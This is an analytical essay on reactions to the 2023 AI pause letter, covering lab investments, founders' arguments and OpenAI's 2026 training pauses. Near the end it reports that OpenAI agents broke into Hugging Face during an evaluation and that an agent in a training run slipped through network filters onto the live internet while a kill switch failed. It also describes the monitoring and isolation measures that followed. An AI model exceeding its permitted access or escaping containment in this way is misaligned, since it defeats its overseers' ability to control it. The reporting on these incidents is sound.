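A cluster of 22,000 H100s soon stopped being exceptional. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists clusters of H100s and similar chips, the largest of which is xAI's Colossus 1, with 200,000 chips, including 150,000 H100s. Tesla has the equivalent of about 66,000 H100s, Meta has 49,152 in two clusters, and the cloud company Voltage Park has 24,000. If CoreWeave had completed Inflection's cluster, it would rank no higher than seventh on that list, with about a ninth as many chips as Colossus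 1. The H100 is also no longer Nvidia's best chip. According to Lockwood, Microsoft says its Fairwater site in Wisconsin has hundreds of thousands of the newer GB200s.

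## How commentators and founders read the investments

As the six months proposed for the pause ended, several journalists and campaigners concluded that AI companies had sped up instead of stopping. They seldom mentioned Inflection or Mistral, and their evidence supports weaker claims than their wording suggests.

### The "firing gun"

Gizmodo offered the boldest reading in October 2023, writing after six months of AI news that the "so-called pause was more like a firing gun". Two of its examples, Amazon's investment in Anthropic and Elon Musk's launch of his AI company xAI, concern new money or new companies. The others include speech and image recognition in OpenAI's GPT, a robotaxi stuck in cement, and a Coca-Cola flavour developed with an AI assistant.

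Hardly any of this involves training a model beyond GPT-4. Meta's reported work on a new chatbot comes closest, but Meta was aiming for a model similar to OpenAI's best, which would probably have stayed within FLI's limit. Gizmodo also faulted OpenAI for ignoring a "plea to pause development", although FLI had said that development in general could continue.

Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, complained in September 2023 that AI companies were "recklessly rushing" to build more powerful systems, according to the Future of Life Institute. Six months later, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies "have not paused. If anything they have sped up". He pointed to "vast investments in infrastructure" for training ever larger models, but didn't name any company's funding round or cluster or give any sums. He was looking back over a full year, twice the length of the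 pause window.

FLI's president, Max Tegmark, thought competition had kept companies from stopping. He believed many corporate leaders privately wanted a pause but were caught in a "race to the bottom" with their rivals, and he concluded that "no company can pause alone". The quotes come from Globeistan's *AI-focused tech firms locked in ‘race to the bottom’, warns MIT professor*, a repost of a Guardian interview.

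Tegmark also told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he "was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause". His main goal had been to let people voice their worries about AI without looking like Luddites. This could be a convenient way to describe a failed campaign, but Google's Sundar Pichai had already guessed in March that the organisers probably meant the letter "as a conversation starter", according to Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*.

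When asked whether the technology had moved faster or slower than he expected over the six months, Tegmark replied, "About as expected." His answer doesn't suggest a sudden surge, but it doesn't rule out an acceleration, since he may have expected one.

None of these retrospectives cites Inflection's funding round and cluster or Mistral's funding round as evidence. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* quotes Reid Hoffman as a co-founder of Inflection without mentioning the $1.3 billion the company had just raised.

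Journalists and analysts who wrote about the two rounds treated them as signs of a boom. Futurum Group's *Generative AI Investment Accelerating* used Inflection's round as its example, while SiliconANGLE's *Generating mania* and Taylor (2023), in *A.I. company raises record $113 million just a month after being founded*, presented Mistral's as a product of the excitement about AI. Fortune (2023) came closer to the letter's subject by pointing out that Inflection meant to surpass GPT-4. But the link between these rounds and the failed pause is mostly implicit and rests on the dates.

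### Three different claims

"The industry sped up when FLI asked it to pause" can mean that nobody paused, that the industry sped up, or that the letter caused it to speed up. Each claim needs different evidence.

In one sense the labs clearly did not pause, because they never made the joint public commitment that FLI wanted. Without the dates and sizes of training runs, it is much harder to show that particular labs kept training models more powerful than GPT-4. The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"* lists Google's forthcoming Gemini, image features for GPT-4 and OpenAI's picture generator DALL-E 3 as signs that nobody had paused, but only Gemini looks like a plausible breach of the proposed pause.

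OpenAI's case is less clear. Suleyman didn't believe Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI was not training GPT-5. "Come on," he told 80,000 Hours, but he gave no evidence and said he didn't know. Even if Altman was telling the truth, OpenAI may have had no such run due to start before October.

To show that the industry sped up, one needs to compare its pace before and after the letter, and ideally estimate what the pace would have been without the letter. A list of product launches can't provide that comparison. Albergotti wrote that companies and consumers had accelerated their adoption of AI, but that can happen without anyone training a new model. The sixfold growth in AI computing power sold per quarter in 2023 is better evidence than anything in the retrospectives, but it began before the letter, with ChatGPT and the H100.

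To show that the letter caused a speed-up, commentators would need evidence that somebody changed their plans because of it, such as an investor's memo or a founder's account. None of them offers any, and Gizmodo's examples show only that the investments happened. The letter may have had this effect by advertising how powerful the technology was, or by making founders hurry to train models before governments stepped in. But Inflection was already looking for money before FLI published the letter.

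### Suleyman's defence

Rob Wiblin made the most direct challenge to Inflection when he interviewed Suleyman for 80,000 Hours. He based it on Suleyman's new book, *The Coming Wave*, rather than on the pause letter. In the book, Suleyman called for "buying time, slowing down" and for using choke points to contain AI, yet he was building one of the world's largest supercomputers. Wiblin asked whether Inflection was helping to speed up a race towards dangerous capabilities that Suleyman wished were not happening.

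Suleyman disagreed. He thought the main threat to the stability of states was the spread of power to too many people, not the existence of the models. He also did not think a training run of the size Inflection planned was dangerous in itself, because he rejected the idea that such a model might suddenly escape, deceive its makers and gather resources.

He also said that the incentives of geopolitical rivalry and researchers' enthusiasm were so strong that "the entire ecosystem of creation defaults to production", so "Me not participating certainly doesn't reduce the likelihood that these models get developed". The best he could do, he said, was to develop them safely and step back from specific capabilities when necessary. He named two, self-improvement and autonomous action, and said that Inflection was working on neither.

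Wiblin asked whether Suleyman meant that other companies would race ahead for profit whatever Inflection did. Suleyman agreed, and added that taking part gave him influence. Inflection was one of seven companies that had signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July, so it could help put safety on the agenda. He had said earlier that people inside the labs who care about safety generally think they have to build the latest models to make progress on it.

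Most of this depends on the claim that nothing changes if one company abstains. To see when that is true, suppose three labs would reach some new level of ability after 12, 14 and 18 months.

| Who holds back | When the first lab gets there | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12 months | none |
| The slowest lab drops out | 12 months | none |
| The fastest lab pauses for six months | 14 months | 2 months |
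| All three pause for six months | 18 months | 6 months |

Inflection was behind OpenAI and Google, so Suleyman was probably right that its absence would not have delayed the most advanced models. Chips were also scarce in 2023, so another company would probably have bought the H100s if Inflection had not ordered them. Over a few years, however, large orders also encourage Nvidia to expand production.

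But Suleyman was talking about whether the models would ever exist, and FLI had asked for a delay. His argument also applies only to labs acting separately, as the last row of the table shows. Mollman reports that Pichai called the problem "sort of a collective action problem". If Pichai is right, Suleyman's answer gives Inflection a good reason not to stop alone, but no reason to refuse a joint pause.

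The table also assumes that the labs don't react to one another, but Wiblin worried that they do. Inflection had only about 40 employees, and its rivals may well have paid it little attention. But it wasn't trying to avoid notice, since it announced "the largest AI cluster in the world."

Inflection's collapse is a rough test of Suleyman's claim. Understanding AI's *The fall of Inflection makes me more skeptical of "scaling laws"* notes that only nine months after Inflection's big funding round, Microsoft hired most of its staff. Other labs kept training larger models without any obvious interruption, which fits the claim. But the collapse is a poor test of what happens when a lab abstains, because Microsoft took over people and computing clusters that would otherwise have left the race.

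Suleyman's claim that Inflection was too minor to affect the race is also in some tension with his claim that it was important enough to influence the rules. They could both be true, since very few companies were at the White House. It is less clear how much that influence achieved. Aguirre told Axios that the voluntary commitments were "not nearly up to the task", and Suleyman wanted governments to make some of them law, beginning with audits of how large each company's latest model was.

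Others objected to the assumption that somebody will always build the next model. Tegmark complained to Albergotti of a "disturbing defeatism" and compared talk of inevitability to psychological warfare. AI Now Institute (2025) criticised the "veneer of inevitability" in the idea that if one company doesn't build human-level AI, another will, and argued that this idea gives governments an excuse to do nothing. Suleyman, however, thought real change would come through regulation.

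### Other investors and founders

Hoffman attacked the letter more sharply than Suleyman did. He told Axios that its authors were "virtue signaling" by claiming that only they truly cared about humanity. "It hurts the cause," he said, because they had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. These objections concern the authors' tactics and motives, not whether a pause would have been a good idea.

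Bill Gates raised practical objections to a pause a few days after the letter became public, less than three months before Inflection announced him as a lead investor. *‘It won’t solve the challenges’* (Pringle, 2023) quotes him as saying, "I don't think asking one particular group to pause solves the challenges." He did not understand who could stop, whether every country would agree to stop, or why they should. He preferred to "identify the tricky areas".

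FLI had addressed its request to all labs, so Gates's phrase "one particular group" is a little unfair. But his question about who could stop everyone was a good one. FLI's fallback, a government moratorium, only partly answered it, because a moratorium would have had to work across borders. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had left Google to warn about the technology, had the same worry about China. Mollman reports that Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, called the pause "not plausibly implementable" about a week after his company's $270 million round.

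Hoffman, Gates and Gomez all had money or a company at stake, but it's not obvious that a pause would have hurt them. A six-month stop at GPT-4's level would have held OpenAI back while Inflection and Cohere caught up. They may have meant what they said, or they may have feared that a temporary limit would become permanent just as they reached it.

Mistral's Arthur Mensch does not seem to have commented publicly on the letter. He argued for taking part because of who would control the technology, telling Fortune (2025) that every region of the world needed to get involved in generative AI "with some level of independence from the American players". On this view, a European company that abstains leaves Europe more dependent on American companies.

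Musk's position is the hardest to interpret because he signed the letter and then began competing in AI. On 16 June 2023, he said that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" but had wanted to put his opinion on record. He announced xAI on 12 July, within the six-month pause the letter had proposed. *Elon Musk once said 'with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.'* (Pastis, 2023) says the company's stated purpose was to "understand the true nature of the universe". xAI had recruited staff from rivals including Google DeepMind, and its adviser was Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that warns about the risks of AI.

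Gizmodo called it a contradiction that Musk had helped warn of a dangerous AI race and then entered it with xAI within four months. Founding a company did not break the letter's terms, and xAI's website then had little more than a list of people and a goal.

Outlook Business' *xAI CEO Musk Says He “Resisted AI Too Long”* reports that Musk later wrote that he had "resisted AI for too long" and had been "living in denial", adding, "Now it is game on". Booth (2025) reports that in 2024 xAI turned an abandoned factory in Memphis into the Colossus supercomputer in 122 days. xAI later carried out the largest training run known to Epoch AI.

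xAI's later progress weakens Suleyman's claim as a general rule. Inflection's absence might have made little difference, but xAI, which had no product in the summer of 2023, was training frontier models two years later. Nobody could have known at the time which of the new companies would matter.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI twice paused on its own, which Tegmark had thought no company could do. Its reasons were much more specific than those FLI had given in 2023.

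OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, explains what led to the first pause. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in the company's safety framework.

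OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards it for good results. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while continuing smaller training runs and tests. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, describes this as pausing "frontier training efforts", which is a bit broader than OpenAI's account.

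Before resuming, OpenAI isolated its research systems more tightly and extended its automated monitoring. It estimated that the monitoring would add roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Fortune (2026) reports that under the new procedures, staff who receive an alert must pause the training run or evaluation unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

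The next failure came on 20 September, when an agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web but found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot service on the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the company's report, quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). (Inference means running a finished or partly trained model.) TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the company's kill switch had failed. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

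In 2023, Suleyman said that serious danger from autonomous models was about a decade away and that he saw none in a large training run itself. Three years later, an agent got out onto the internet during one. The incident doesn't directly refute him, because he was talking about chatbots that could not act on their own. But by then the industry had built the kind of autonomy that he had said should make companies step back.

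The September pause was stricter than FLI's request in that it covered evaluation and some uses of existing models as well as training, but it was otherwise far more modest. FLI had wanted every leading lab to stop for at least six months and agree on safety rules audited by outsiders. OpenAI stopped for less than two weeks and set its own conditions for restarting, which were to close the gap and test the system further.

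During that pause, OpenAI also moved closer to FLI's position on safety rules. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, the documentation would be a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI treats that standard as an aspiration.

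So "no company can pause alone" was too strong, at least for a pause of a few weeks, but the pressure Tegmark described was real. Five days before OpenAI announced its first pause, Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported that Grok 4.6, from Musk's company SpaceX, had scored about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max on a closely watched index. With a rival this close, OpenAI could lose its position by stopping even briefly.

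Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman made much the same point in a post summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). They said that pausing had been a competitive disadvantage and that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground, so they proposed common thresholds that no developer could pass without showing that its safeguards were adequate. They did not specify the exact thresholds, whereas FLI had named GPT-4 as its limit.
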